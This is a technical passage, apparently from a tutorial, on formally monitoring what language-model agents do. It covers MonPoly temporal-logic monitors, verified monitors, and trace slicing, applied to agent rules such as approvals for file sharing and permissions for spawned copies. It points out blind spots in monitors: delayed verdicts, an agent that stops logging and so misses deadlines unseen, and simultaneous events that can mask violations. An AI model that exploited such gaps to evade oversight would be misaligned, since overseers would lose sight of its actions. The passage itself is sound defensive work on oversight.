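The argument deals with the infinite supply of names but not with unlimited storage. The agent that keeps every account treats all accounts alike, but its list still grows. The argument also requires that the program do nothing else with the values, such as sorting files by name or reading a date from a file name. Each rule must concern a fixed number of objects, and to check a limit of 50 live copies, we would have to follow 51.

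### Whether a language-model agent fits

A language model reads file names as text, so renaming files can change what an agent built on it does. When tidying a folder, for example, the agent may well delete `tmp_17.txt` and leave `payroll_final.xlsx` alone. Such an agent is not data-independent, so the proofs in this section don't strictly apply to it.

We can get around this by treating the language model as an external service that may request any action with any values. The model of the agent then describes only the surrounding program, which receives the requests and decides whether to carry them out. Every real run of the agent is therefore also a run of this model of the agent. Any rule or limit on the number of objects that holds in all the model's runs also holds for the agent.

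A proof that an outcome is possible in the model doesn't establish that the real agent can reach it. De Giacomo and colleagues, for example, verify that their warehouse can always be emptied eventually. A similar proof for an agent would show that the surrounding program permits the necessary actions, but the language model might never request them.

This approach can prove only what the surrounding program enforces. The temporary-file agent obeys the sharing rule because the program allows `share` only for approved files. Without that condition, verification fails immediately, even if the language model has asked for approval every time so far. We also can't prove that the agent eventually deletes every file, because it might never request a deletion. I think verification is still worthwhile because it can reveal a second sharing tool that nobody connected to the approval check.

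The model also has to include everything the agent can do. That is realistic for an agent with a dozen narrow tools, but a command line lets an agent rename files, start processes and upload data in ways that nobody listed. To cover these actions, the model would have to allow almost any change after each command, and then hardly any rule would hold in all of the model's runs. We can still check such an agent's runs as they happen.

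## Monitoring a run with MonPoly

A monitor checks an agent's events as they happen and needs no model of the agent. But the sharing rule begins with "for every file f and every recipient r", and no program can try every possible name. MonPoly instead searches for violations. The agent can break the rule only by sharing a file, so at any time point only finitely many file-recipient pairs can violate it, and MonPoly can list them in a table.

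Basin and colleagues designed MonPoly for rules of the form `always ∀x. φ`. The monitor drops `always` and the quantifiers after it, and looks for bindings that make the negation of φ true. For the sharing rule, the negation is

`share(f, r) and not once[0,24h] ∃u. approve(u, f)`

The variables f and r are now free. At each time point, MonPoly computes all bindings of f and r that make this formula true and reports each one as a violation.

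### From subformulas to tables

MonPoly evaluates the formula bottom-up, starting with the predicates. The result for each subformula is a finite table, with one column for each free variable and one row for each binding that makes the subformula true. The operations are the usual ones for databases:

- For a predicate such as `share(f, r)`, the rows come from the current events.
- For `φ and ψ`, the monitor combines each row of φ's table with each row of ψ's table that has the same values for the variables they share. This is a join.
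- For `φ and not ψ`, it starts with φ's table and deletes every row that matches a row of ψ's table. This is an anti-join.
- For `φ or ψ`, it puts the rows of both tables together.
- For `∃x. φ`, it deletes the column for x and merges any rows that have become equal.

Temporal operators also need information about other time points. In the 2008 algorithm behind MonPoly, Basin and colleagues treat each temporal subformula as an additional predicate whose table the monitor computes itself. The rest of the formula then has no temporal operators and is an ordinary database query.

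For `φ since_I ψ`, the monitor stores bindings together with an age, which is the time since ψ was true of them. At each new time point, it updates this store in four steps:

1. Add the elapsed time to every age, and delete the rows that are now too old for the interval I.
2. Delete the rows whose binding doesn't satisfy φ at the current time point.
3. Add the bindings that satisfy ψ now, with age 0.
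4. Output the bindings whose age has reached the lower end of I.

For `(not stop(c)) since ∃p. spawn(p, c)`, step 2 deletes a copy from the store when that copy stops. For `once`, φ is `true`, so step 2 deletes nothing. Step 4 matters when the interval doesn't start at 0. If the sharing rule used `once[1h,24h]`, a new approval would be in the store for an hour before it counted.

### The sharing rule on six events

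In the following trace, nobody approves f2, and the approval of f1 expires before the agent shares f1 a second time. Each column after the event shows the table for one subformula, except the last, which shows the table for the whole formula. A dash marks an empty table.

| Time point | Time | Event | `∃u. approve(u, f)` | `once[0,24h] …`, with ages | `share(f, r)` | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
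| 0 | Mon 09:00 | approve(ana, f1) | f1 | f1 (0 h) | – | – |
| 1 | Mon 10:00 | share(f1, bob) | – | f1 (1 h) | (f1, bob) | – |
| 2 | Mon 11:00 | share(f2, bob) | – | f1 (2 h) | (f2, bob) | (f2, bob) |
| 3 | Mon 19:00 | approve(dan, f3) | f3 | f1 (10 h), f3 (0 h) | – | – |
| 4 | Tue 09:00 | share(f3, carol) | – | f1 (24 h), f3 (14 h) | (f3, carol) | – |
| 5 | Tue 10:00 | share(f1, carol) | – | f3 (15 h) | (f1, carol) | (f1, carol) |

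At time point 0, the table for `approve(u, f)` has the single row (ana, f1). The quantifier removes the column for u, leaving f1, which enters the store with age 0. Nothing is shared, so the table of violations is empty.

At time point 1, the agent shares f1 with Bob. The anti-join finds f1 in the store and deletes the row (f1, bob). At time point 2, the anti-join finds no row for f2 in the store, so (f2, bob) remains and MonPoly reports it.

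On Tuesday at 09:00, the approval of f1 is exactly 24 hours old. The interval [0,24h] includes its upper end, so the row stays in the store. An hour later the approval is 25 hours old, so step 1 deletes the row. When the agent then shares f1 with Carol, the anti-join finds no matching row, so (f1, carol) is a violation. If Ana had approved f1 again on Monday afternoon, the store would have contained a newer row for f1, and this share would not have been a violation.

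The monitor never rereads old events, because the store contains everything it still needs. The store doesn't record who approved a file. The equivalent formula `∃u. once[0,24h] approve(u, f)` would need a separate row for each approver of each file. Basin and colleagues generally recommend moving quantifiers inwards to keep the tables small.

### Waiting for the future

With only past operators, MonPoly can report a violation as soon as it has read the event. Future operators delay the verdict. Take the rule that the agent closes every account within 30 days, whose negation is

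`open(a) and not eventually[0,30d] close(a)`

Suppose the agent opens a1 and a2 on day 1, closes a1 on day 20 and closes a2 on day 45, and the log contains nothing else. The deadline for a2 passes on day 31, but the monitor can't report the violation until day 45. It tracks time only through the timestamps in the log, and until the day 45 event arrives, a delayed entry could still show a2 closing on day 30. An agent that stops producing log entries can therefore miss a deadline without the monitor reporting it. The easiest fix is to add a time point to the log at regular intervals, such as every hour, even if nothing has happened.

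By default, MonPoly adds a last time point to a recorded log, with the largest timestamp it can represent, and evaluates the formula as if nothing happens after the log ends. An account that the agent opened yesterday and has not yet closed then counts as never closed. With the option `-nonewlastts`, MonPoly does not add this time point and gives no verdict on deadlines beyond the end of the log.

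MonPoly rejects future operators without an upper time limit, because it might have to wait forever. For a finished log, we can often replace `eventually` by `eventually[0,N]`, where N is larger than the last timestamp. Basin and colleagues warn that the two formulas aren't always equivalent, and that the output may not appear until MonPoly has read the whole log.

### Which formulas MonPoly can evaluate

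The other restrictions keep the tables finite. The formula `not approve(u, f)` is true of almost every pair of names, so no finite table can hold its result. The sharing rule can still use this negation because `share(f, r)` comes first and supplies the values of f, so the monitor only checks the files the agent is sharing.

MonPoly checks the form of each formula before it starts. Schneider, Basin and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, give an exact definition of the monitorable formulas for VeriMon, the verified counterpart of MonPoly. Predicates are always monitorable, and so are `φ and ψ` and `∃x. φ` if their parts are. The remaining cases have conditions:

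| Formula | Condition | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| `φ and not ψ` | φ contains every free variable of ψ | in `stop(c) and not delete(f)`, f can be any file that the agent isn't deleting |
| `φ or ψ` | φ and ψ have the same free variables | in `stop(c) or delete(f)`, f can be anything when c stops |
| `φ since ψ` | ψ contains every free variable of φ | the formula is true as soon as ψ is, whatever the other variables are |
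| `φ until ψ` | the same, and the interval has an upper limit | the same, or the monitor waits for ever |
| `t = t'` | at least one side is a constant | `x = y` is true for infinitely many pairs |

The left side of `since` or `until` may also be negated, as in our definition of a live copy. MonPoly also accepts a negation without free variables, such as `not ∃f ∃r. share(f, r)`, because such a formula is either true or false at each time point.

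These conditions concern each part of a formula, so they also exclude some formulas whose final result is finite. Suppose each time point records which files have a backup, as `backup(f)`, and the agent may not delete a file that has lacked a backup at any time point in the last seven days. The violations are

`delete(f) and once[0,7d] not backup(f)`

Only the files in `delete(f)` can appear in the result, but the monitor would first have to store the infinite table for `not backup(f)`. Basin and colleagues repair a formula of this form in their 2008 paper by bringing the missing values inside:

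`delete(f) and once[0,7d] (not backup(f) and eventually[0,7d] delete(f))`

The part with `eventually` restricts the inner table to files that the agent deletes within seven days. This doesn't change the meaning, since every relevant file is about to be deleted at those earlier time points. But the monitor now has to wait up to seven days for each verdict. I'd rather take the values from the past by replacing the part with `eventually` with `(not delete(f)) since create(f)`. That gives an immediate verdict, and it only counts a missing backup from the moment the file exists, which is probably what the rule was meant to do.

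### The report that no manager approved

MonPoly applies some rewritings by itself, but others need a person. One example is the faulty formula we saw earlier for the policy that a manager must approve each published report within six days. If we enter it as

`publish(r) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,6] approve(m,r)`

and ask MonPoly to negate it, we get `publish(r) and not eventually[0,6] approve(m, r)`. The variable m occurs only in the negated part, so MonPoly rejects the formula. If nobody approves report r1, the formula is true of r1 together with Ana, Dan and every other possible name. The violation concerns the report, and no particular manager is responsible for it.

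Adding `FORALL m.` at the front doesn't help, because MonPoly fails to turn the negation of that formula into a monitorable one. Basin and colleagues therefore write the negated rule by hand:

`publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] EXISTS m. approve(m,r)`

Now r is the only free variable, and the table of violations has a single row, r1. We have to run this version without having MonPoly negate it, because it already describes the violations.

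The rejection was useful because the original formula mistakenly requires approval from everybody instead of one manager. If MonPoly rejects a formula over a variable that occurs only under a negation, a missing ∃ is the first thing to check for.

### Storing infinite tables as automata

Basin and colleagues also give a version of the 2008 algorithm without the restrictions on negation and quantifiers. It uses automatic structures, in which a finite automaton represents each table. The automaton reads a name letter by letter and accepts it if it belongs in the table. To store "every file except f1", we take the automaton that accepts only f1 and swap its accepting and rejecting states. For a table with two columns, the automaton reads both names in parallel, with padding symbols added to the end of the shorter one.

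Applying a join, union, negation or quantifier to automata produces another automaton, so the monitor can evaluate any formula whose future operators have a time limit. It could accept the backup rule as we first wrote it. But Schneider and colleagues describe this version of the monitor as orders of magnitude less efficient than the one that uses finite tables, so it is usually better to rewrite the rule slightly.

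### Running the tool

MonPoly takes three text files. The signature file, here `agent.sig`, lists the predicates and the types of their arguments:

```
approve(string,string)
share(string,string)
```

The formula file, `sharing.mfotl`, contains the negated rule:

```
share(f,r) AND NOT ONCE[0,24h] EXISTS u. approve(u,f)
```

The log file, `run.log`, has a timestamp and the events for each time point. The default unit is one second, so our trace looks like this if we count from Monday at 09:00:

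```
@0 approve (ana,f1)
@3600 share (f1,bob)
@7200 share (f2,bob)
@36000 approve (dan,f3)
@86400 share (f3,carol)
@90000 share (f1,carol)
```

We start the monitor with

```
monpoly -sig agent.sig -formula sharing.mfotl -log run.log
```

In the output format of version 1.1.7, the two violations are

```
@7200. (time-point 2): (f2,bob)
@90000. (time-point 5): (f1,carol)
```

If we leave out `-log`, MonPoly reads events from standard input, so another program can send them as they happen. We can also write the rule without negating it, as `share(f,r) IMPLIES ONCE[0,24h] EXISTS u. approve(u,f)`, and add the option `-negate`.

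A line can list several events after one timestamp, and MonPoly treats them as simultaneous, which can hide a violation. If one line contains both share(f2, bob) and approve(ana, f2), the rule holds even if the approval came a moment after the share, because `once` includes the present. Events whose order matters need separate lines, which may have the same timestamp.

On SourceForge, the developers call MonPoly a prototype, and they have moved its source code to Bitbucket.

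The option `-check` analyses a formula without monitoring anything. Basin and colleagues demonstrate it on the $10,000 withdrawal limit, which uses an aggregation, with the negation left out by mistake:

| Part of the output | Content |
|---|---|
| formula after rewriting | `(NOT s <- SUM a; u …) OR s <= 10000` |
| free variables | s, u |
| cause of the rejection | `NOT s <- SUM a; u …` |
| reason | a `NOT` with free variables has to be part of `phi AND NOT psi`, or on the left of `SINCE` or `UNTIL` |

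MonPoly has turned `IMPLIES` into `OR`, which leaves the `NOT` without another conjunct to supply values for s and u. The formula becomes monitorable with `-negate`. The sharing rule has the same problem without `-negate`, because its rewritten form begins with `NOT share(f,r)`.

Even so, *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) notes that it can be difficult to see what is wrong with a formula that MonPoly rejects as not monitorable, although the paper's own simple rules caused no such trouble. The paper recommends MonPoly for rules about requests and responses, partly because it handles both past and future operators.

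### A monitor with a correctness proof

A mistake in the monitor could make it miss a violation or report one that did not occur. To rule this out, Schneider and colleagues developed VeriMon, whose algorithm closely follows MonPoly's, and proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

VeriMon comes with a proof that every violation it reports is real. The proof also shows that, for any monitorable formula, VeriMon eventually reports every violation, provided that the trace goes on long enough for the formula's deadlines to pass. It uses an invariant that states exactly what each stored table contains after any number of events. For our rule, the invariant implies that the store contains exactly the files approved in the last 24 hours. The invariant holds at the start, and each step of the algorithm preserves it.

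*Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2019) contains about 3,000 lines of definitions and proofs, published for others to check. Isabelle then generated about 2,800 lines of OCaml code from the verified algorithm and a library it uses. The code that reads the formula and the log comes from MonPoly and has not been proved correct, and neither have the 130 or so lines that connect it to the algorithm.

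VeriMon was slower than MonPoly, processing roughly 4,000 events per second against MonPoly's 23,000 on a formula with past and future operators. In *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, Basin, Dardinier and colleagues later added aggregations, regular expressions and faster joins, and proved the extended monitor correct as well.

A verified monitor is also useful for testing faster ones. In differential testing, we give several programs the same input and investigate any differences in their outputs. Schneider and colleagues generated random formulas with two to five operators and up to six free variables. For each combination of operator count and variable count, they used 1,000 formulas and ran each on four random traces of 20 to 100 time points.

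Two errors were found in MonPoly. After reading a whole log, it could report a violation at a time point that didn't exist. The other error, in a heavily optimised part of the program, gave wrong results for some formulas of the form `φ and not (ψ since φ)` when the variables occurred in a different order in the two copies of φ.

DejaVu differed from the standard semantics in three ways, all involving equalities or other comparisons. It couldn't read a formula that contained comparisons but no predicates. If a variable occurs in a comparison, its quantifier ranges only over the values seen so far, as DejaVu's developers had documented. As a result, `∃x. x = 24` can be false if no event has contained 24 yet. DejaVu also doesn't count constants in the formula as seen, so it missed violations of a rule that required an event P(24). Schneider and colleagues consider these problems less severe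 than MonPoly's errors, but any of them could disable part of a rule without warning.

### Verdicts with a proof attached

VeriMon's users have to trust a proof about the whole algorithm, and its output contains no reasons. WhyMon, which Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, developed, outputs a proof for each verdict. On our trace, a proof of the violation at time point 5 has this structure:

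- The sharing rule fails for f1 and Carol at time point 5.
  - The log contains share(f1, carol) at time point 5.
  - No approval of f1 lies in the last 24 hours, which cover time points 1 to 5.
    - At each of these time points, the log contains no event approve(u, f1), whatever u is.

This lets a reader see at once that Ana's approval at time point 0 came too early. The phrase "whatever u is" covers infinitely many names, so WhyMon divides all names into finitely many groups and gives one proof for each group. Names that occur in the log may need separate groups, but all other names can share a single group because swapping them doesn't change whether the formula is true.

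WhyMon handles free variables in a similar way. In an example from Lima and colleagues, an author may publish a file only if the author's current manager has approved it in the last seven days. At one time point, WhyMon divides the authors into Alice, Bob, Charlie and everybody else, and then divides the files separately for each. A user can look up the verdict and its proof for each combination. Charlie violates the policy by publishing file 152, because Mallory approved it ten days earlier and nobody has approved it since.

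A separate program checks each proof against the log and the formula. Lima and colleagues proved this checker correct in Isabelle/HOL, so it will reject any wrong verdict caused by an error in the much more complicated monitor.

WhyMon also explains why a rule holds, which can expose a badly written rule. No trace could violate the earlier formula that used `∃f ∃r` where it needed `∀f ∀r`. VeriMon's correctness proof doesn't help with such mistakes, because it only guarantees the right answer for the formula we wrote. A proof from WhyMon would show that the formula held because some unrelated file wasn't being shared, and a reader would probably notice that this is no reason to accept the trace.

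WhyMon works with groups of names instead of finite tables, so it doesn't need most of the restrictions of the monitorable fragment. Future operators still need a time limit, and formulas can't compare two variables for equality. With such a comparison, names outside the log no longer all behave alike, since two of them can be equal or different. WhyMon therefore can't check our rule that a process needs consent to write to another process's file, which contains `p ≠ q`.

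### Changing a rule during a run

An agent may run for months, and its rules can change in that time. We could restart the monitor with the new rules on the complete log, but we would need to have kept the log, and rereading it takes time. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) studies when a monitor can switch to a new rule using only the information it has already stored.

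The main example is an authority that must notify users within 30 days of processing their data. If a new law reduces the limit to 15 days, the monitor can apply the new limit immediately because it already tracks how long each notification has been outstanding, up to the old limit.

Our table shows why the opposite change is harder. Suppose that on Tuesday at 10:00, just after time point 5, the organisation extends the validity of approvals from 24 to 48 hours. Sharing f1 again at 11:00 is then permitted, because Ana's approval is 26 hours old. But the monitor has already deleted the row for f1 and can't distinguish f1 from a file that nobody ever approved, so it would report a violation. These false alarms can only occur during the first 24 hours after the change. After that, every approval in the 48-hour window was either still stored when the change was made or received later. Shortening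 the window to 12 hours would cause no problem, because the stored ages show which approvals are recent enough.

Whether a change is possible also depends on how we wrote the old rule. Hublet and colleagues look at monitors that store information separately for each subformula, as MonPoly does. A monitor for `once P or once Q` records whether P has occurred, so it can switch to `once P`. The formula `once (P or Q)` means the same, but its monitor records only whether at least one of the two has occurred, so it can't switch. If we expect to drop one of two kinds of approval later, giving each its own `once` keeps that change possible.

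For propositional rules with past operators, an algorithm can always decide whether a change is possible. Hublet and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete without time intervals and EXPSPACE-complete with intervals and whole-number timestamps. If timestamps can be real numbers, the time needed is not primitive recursive, which makes the general algorithm impractical for difficult cases.

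These results don't cover rules with quantifiers. For MonPoly, Hublet and colleagues point to an algorithm by Yuan that can switch between some pairs of first-order rules. It is sound but incomplete, so every switch it makes is correct, but it can miss possible ones. I doubt a complete algorithm exists for all of MFOTL, because Hublet and colleagues show that deciding about policy changes is at least as hard as satisfiability, which is undecidable once a logic has quantifiers.

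## Monitoring by splitting the trace into one slice per object

MonPoly checks all files together and keeps table rows for them, whereas parametric trace slicing gives each file its own small monitor. We write the rule as if only one file existed, and a program passes each event to the relevant monitors. These can be ordinary finite-state machines or LTL monitors because each handles only one file.

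Roşu and Chen (2012), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, define the method for rules in any formalism. The symbol Λ (a capital lambda) in front of a rule lists its parameters, the variables that distinguish one monitor from another. Without its deadline, the sharing rule becomes

`Λf. always (share → once approve)`

The part after the dot is the LTL formula that failed when one "approved" flag was shared by all files. It works here because approving f1 changes only the monitor for f1. Λ resembles ∀, but it gives a separate verdict for each binding, and the part after the dot can also describe forbidden behaviour.

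The property checked on each slice doesn't have to be a temporal formula. For example, Roşu and Chen use a context-free grammar to require that every function releases a lock as often as it acquires it. A finite-state machine can't check this because function calls can be nested to any depth.

### What a slice contains

Each event has a name and a binding. For the rule above we record only the file, so approve(f1) has the name `approve` and the binding f = f1. A binding θ′ is part of a binding θ, written θ′ ⊑ θ, if θ gives the same value to every variable that has a value in θ′. The slice of a trace τ for θ, written τ↾θ, has a two-line definition:

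- The slice of the empty trace is empty.
- When the trace grows by an event e with binding θ′, the slice grows by the bare name e if θ′ ⊑ θ, and otherwise stays the same.

The slice τ↾θ keeps the events of the trace τ whose binding is part of θ and drops their data. If P is the rule for a single object, the verdict for θ is P(τ↾θ).

Roşu and Chen's main example comes from Java, where a collection is an object that holds other objects and an iterator steps through them. A program shouldn't change a collection while an iterator is still stepping through it. This regular expression describes a violation:

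`Λc, i. createIter next* updateColl+ next`

The star means "any number of times" and the plus means "at least once". Consider the trace createIter(c1, i1), next(i1), createIter(c1, i2), updateColl(c1), next(i1). It has two slices for a collection together with an iterator:

| Binding | Slice | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| c1, i1 | createIter next updateColl next | yes |
| c1, i2 | createIter updateColl | no |

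The update belongs to both slices because its binding, c = c1, is part of both slices' bindings. An event without data belongs to every slice.

The definition also excludes events that bind more parameters than θ. The slice for c1 alone contains only `updateColl`, although both `createIter` events involve c1. Including them would mix the histories of two iterators, just as the single flag mixed the histories of two files.

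### Parents and copies

Suppose a copy may act only if a user has allowed its parent to have working copies. We need three events: allow(p) for the parent p, spawn(p, c) for the parent and its copy c, and act(c) for the copy.

`Λp, c. always ((act and once spawn) → once allow)`

Here is a trace with two parents and two copies: allow(p1), spawn(p1, c1), spawn(p2, c2), act(c1), act(c2), allow(p2). These are all its slices:

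| Binding | Slice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| empty | – | holds |
| p1 | allow | holds |
| p2 | allow | holds |
| c1 | act | holds |
| c2 | act | holds |
| p1, c1 | allow spawn act | holds |
| p1, c2 | allow act | holds |
| p2, c1 | act allow | holds |
| p2, c2 | spawn act allow | violated |

Copy c2 acted before anyone had allowed p2, and the later permission doesn't undo the violation. The slices for (p1, c2) and (p2, c1) contain no `spawn`, so the rule holds for them trivially.

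### Building the slices as the trace grows

If we applied the definition directly, we would have to choose a binding and read the whole trace again for each one. A monitor can't do this because it doesn't know which objects will appear. Roşu and Chen's algorithm reads each event once. It keeps a table with one slice per known binding and starts with only the empty binding. For an event e with binding θ, it does the following:

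1. Combine θ with every known binding that doesn't contradict it. Two bindings contradict each other if they give the same variable different values.
2. For each combined binding that is not yet in the table, find the largest known binding that is part of it, and copy that binding's slice.
3. Add e to the slice of every combined binding.

On our trace, the table grows as follows:

| Time point | Event | New bindings, with the source of the copy | Known bindings that receive the event |
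|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | allow(p1) | p1, from empty | – |
| 1 | spawn(p1, c1) | (p1, c1), from p1 | – |
| 2 | spawn(p2, c2) | (p2, c2), from empty | – |
| 3 | act(c1) | c1, from empty | (p1, c1) |
| 4 | act(c2) | c2, from empty; (p1, c2), from p1 | (p2, c2) |
| 5 | allow(p2) | p2, from empty; (p2, c1), from c1 | (p2, c2) |

At time point 1, the binding (p1, c1) is new, but its slice must include the earlier permission for p1, so the algorithm copies the slice for p1.

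Copying one existing slice is always enough to create the new one. Every earlier event that belongs in the new slice has a binding that is part of the new binding, so these earlier bindings can't contradict each other. The table contains every combination of compatible bindings seen so far, including the combination of exactly these. This combination is the largest known part of the new binding, and its slice already contains all the earlier events that belong in the new slice.

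A real monitor stores only the state that the ordinary monitor has reached on each slice, not the slice itself. It copies that state for a new binding and updates it with each event. For our rule, four states are enough: nothing relevant yet, spawned, allowed and violated. Memory then depends on the number of bindings and not on the length of their slices. Roşu and Chen also add an index that lists, for each binding, the larger ones that contain it, so an event with a known binding can reach the right monitors without a search through the whole table.

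### How the combinations multiply

Two parents and two copies gave nine monitors, because each variable has two possible values and can also be unset. With 100 parents and 100 copies, there can be up to 101 × 101 = 10,201 monitors. A third variable with 100 values raises the maximum to 1,030,301.

Roşu and Chen work through a trace of 11 events with three variables, a, b and c. The trace has two values for a and one each for b and c. Each variable can also be unbound, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 bindings. The first event with a value for b doubles the table of bindings from three entries to six, and the first with a value for c doubles it again. They report that tables in real applications can reach billions of entries.

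*A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (Reger, 2017) gives a worst case that is exponential in the length of the trace. That seems too pessimistic for a fixed rule, because n values for each of v variables give at most (n + 1)^v bindings. The number is often much smaller when events link the variables. In our rule about consent to write to another process's file, write(p, f) and make(q, f) combine only if they concern the same file.

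Many of the combinations are useless. Reger and Rydeheard (2021), in *From parametric trace slicing to rule systems*, define when a monitor can drop one. A binding is redundant if it has the same state as the next smaller one in the table, and if every path from there to a violation includes events that supply its values again. In our example, this leaves four of the nine:

- The binding c1 is redundant because c1 has only acted, and a violation would first need a spawn event that names c1 again.
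- The bindings (p1, c1), (p1, c2) and (p2, c1) are redundant because the monitors for p1 and p2 already record that these parents have permission.
- The binding c2 is redundant for the same reason as c1.

Reger and Rydeheard tested the idea by translating the iterator rule into a rule system, a program that stores facts and rewrites them after each event. On a trace of 113,333 events, the direct translation took 175 seconds, and a version without the redundant bindings took 53 seconds.

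An older version of JavaMOP, a slicing monitor for Java programs, avoided most combinations by requiring the first event of every slice to set all the parameters. This requirement excludes our rule, because a user allows p1 before p1 has any copies. The newer version drops the requirement but still takes the shortcut when a rule permits it.

Some memory growth is unavoidable. Roşu and Chen give the example of a server that must authenticate each key before using it. Any monitor for this rule has to store every authenticated key, so its memory can grow for as long as new keys arrive. The same is true of the parents that users have allowed.

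### Overhead in Java programs

Roşu and Chen compared JavaMOP with its commercial successor RV and with Tracematches, an older tool that matches regular expressions with variables. They ran 15 programs, mostly from version 9.12 of DaCapo, a standard Java benchmark suite, on a Pentium 4. The table shows how much a monitor for the iterator rule slowed some of the programs.

| Program | Time without a monitor | Tracematches | JavaMOP | RV |
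|---|---|---|---|---|
| bloat | 3.6 s | +19,194% | +569% | +251% |
| pmd | 8.3 s | +1,423% | +162% | +123% |
| avrora | 13.6 s | +637% | +311% | +118% |
| h2 | 18.7 s | +128% | +9% | +4% |
| xalan | 20.3 s | +27% | +7% | +2% |

With Tracematches, the bloat benchmark took over 11 minutes instead of 3.6 seconds. Bloat is an extreme case, with about 940,000 iterators and 81 million events for this rule. JavaMOP slowed 11 of the 15 programs by less than 10%.

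A similar rule about maps has three variables: a map, a collection made from it and an iterator. On this rule, Tracematches failed to finish within an hour on five programs, while JavaMOP and RV finished on all of them. But Tracematches sometimes needed far less memory. For the iterator rule on bloat, it peaked at 7.7 MB, against 147 MB for JavaMOP and 79 MB for RV.

These measurements are from around 2010 and are a poor guide to current tools. Still, RV handled bloat's 81 million events in about nine extra seconds, which suggests that speed is unlikely to be a problem for an agent that makes a few tool calls per second. For an agent that runs for months, the number of stored bindings probably matters more than speed.

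### "For all" and "there is" in front of the rule

The main limitation of Roşu and Chen's method is that Λ can appear only at the front of a rule. They accept this because the method treats the rest of the rule as a black box, so another Λ cannot be placed inside it.

Many rules fit this form. If every reviewer must approve a file before the agent shares it, we can log reviewer(u) for each reviewer and move "for every reviewer" to the front:

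`Λu, f. always ((share and once reviewer) → once approve)`

The sharing rule requires approval from only one user. Making u a parameter would turn "some user" into "every user", the same mistake as earlier, so we leave the user out of the approve event, as in the first formula of this section.

But leaving out the user doesn't work if one person has to answer for everything the agent shares. Quantified event automata (QEAs) can express this rule. A QEA is a finite-state machine with a list of ∀ and ∃ quantifiers in front, and the tool MarQ monitors such automata. Take the trace approve(ana, f1), share(f1), approve(dan, f2), share(f2), and the requirement that `approve` comes before `share`. There are four slices with both a user and a file:

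| User | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | approve share: holds | share: violated |
| Dan | share: violated | approve share: holds |

With `∃u ∀f` in front, the rule holds only if there is a row in which every slice complies. There is no such row, so the agent has broken the rule. With `∀f ∃u`, the rule holds if every column has at least one slice that complies. Both columns do, so the agent has followed the rule.

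The quantifiers are still outside the automaton, which can change the verdict when approvals expire. Suppose Ana approves f1 on Monday and the agent shares it immediately. On Thursday, Dan approves f1 and the agent shares it again. The sharing rule in MFOTL permits both shares because a different user can satisfy it at each share. A QEA that starts with `∀f ∃u` reports a violation because it requires one user whose approvals cover both shares.

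QEAs also have local variables, which store data without creating new slices. In an auction example from Reger and Rydeheard, every bid must be higher than the last, and a seller may not sell an item until the bids reach its reserve price. Each item has its own slice, in which local variables hold the reserve price and the latest bid. If the bid amount were a parameter, bids of 5 and 7 on the same item would end up in different slices, and no monitor could compare them. JavaMOP can do the same calculations, but in program code attached to the events.

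Reger and Rydeheard say that rules seldom need ∃ and leave it out of their 2021 translation. They may be right about Java programs, where most rules concern the correct use of particular objects, but rules about who may approve an agent's actions seem more likely to need ∃.

### Which temporal formulas we can slice

Reger and Rydeheard have also translated formulas of a first-order temporal logic into automata that use slicing. They identify suitable formulas by their syntax, so a tool can check whether translating a given formula is safe.

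Not every formula is suitable, even with all its quantifiers at the front. Suppose the agent has to scan a file for secrets immediately before sharing it:

`∀f. always (share(f) → previous scan(f))`

This formula is false on the trace scan(f1), scan(f2), share(f1), because the event just before share(f1) is scan(f2). The slice for f1 is `scan share`, and the formula holds on it, because removing the events about other files changes which event "previous" refers to.

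A formula with only ∀ at the front is safe to slice if its value stays the same when we insert or remove time points at which none of its events occur. This holds for `always (share → once approve)`, because an unrelated event neither shares nor approves the file. The condition fails for `previous` and `next`, and for formulas such as `always scan`, which any unrelated event would make false.

The sliced version of the scanning rule is probably the one we want, because the agent should be allowed to scan several files before it shares the first. With slicing, "previous" means the previous recorded event about the same file. If we also record edits, the rule correctly forbids editing a file between its scan and its sharing. In MFOTL we would have to express this with `since`.

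Slicing also differs from MFOTL in that it quantifies only over the names seen so far, as DejaVu's `forall` does. This makes no difference for rules with a guard, such as the sharing rule.

### Removing monitors for dead objects

Java's garbage collector frees the memory of objects that a program can no longer reach. A slicing monitor can use this to shrink its own table. It refers to the objects through weak references, which don't keep them in memory. Once an object is gone, no later event can involve it, so some monitors are no longer needed and can be removed from the table.

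JavaMOP, as Roşu and Chen describe it, removes a monitor only when all the objects in its binding are gone. RV removes it as soon as no violation is possible. For example, every violation involving collection c3 and iterator i7 ends with next(i7), so RV can discard their monitor once i7 is gone, even if c3 still exists. If c3 disappears first, RV keeps the monitor because i7 could still cause a violation. Reger points out that this depends on the monitor's state. If the program never changed c3, the update needed for a violation can no longer happen, so the monitor can be discarded too.

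For the iterator rule on bloat, RV created 1.9 million monitors and marked 1.8 million of them as unnecessary during the run. At most about 19,600 iterators existed at any one time.

A monitor can also detect a violation when an object becomes unreachable. Normally, it can't report a violation of a rule such as "the program eventually closes every file it opens", because the rule has no deadline. But once the program can no longer reach an open file, it can never close that file. Reger suggests treating the loss of an object as an event in the rule itself, so that the monitor reports a violation at that moment. An early version of JavaMOP missed such violations because it discarded the monitor, but its developers later fixed this.

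An agent's files and copies are not Java objects, so the monitor has to detect from the trace when they are gone. In our example, a violation needs act(c2), so the monitor could discard every monitor for c2 after stop(c2). If each copy also has to report its result eventually, stop(c2) without an earlier report is a violation. Both the discarding and this verdict assume that a stopped copy can't act again. A monitor that checks this assumption has to keep its record of stopped copies.

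Names also have to be unique. Reger found that in recorded logs of Java programs, a new object sometimes had the same identity number as an earlier object that no longer existed. A slicing monitor then treats the two as one object, just as MFOTL does with a deleted and recreated report.txt.

### Choosing between slicing and MFOTL

| Type of rule | Example | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| order of events about each object | a stopped copy never acts again | slicing |
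| deadlines | the agent closes every account within 30 days | MFOTL |
| "there is" inside the rule | each share needs approval from someone who is still a reviewer | MFOTL |
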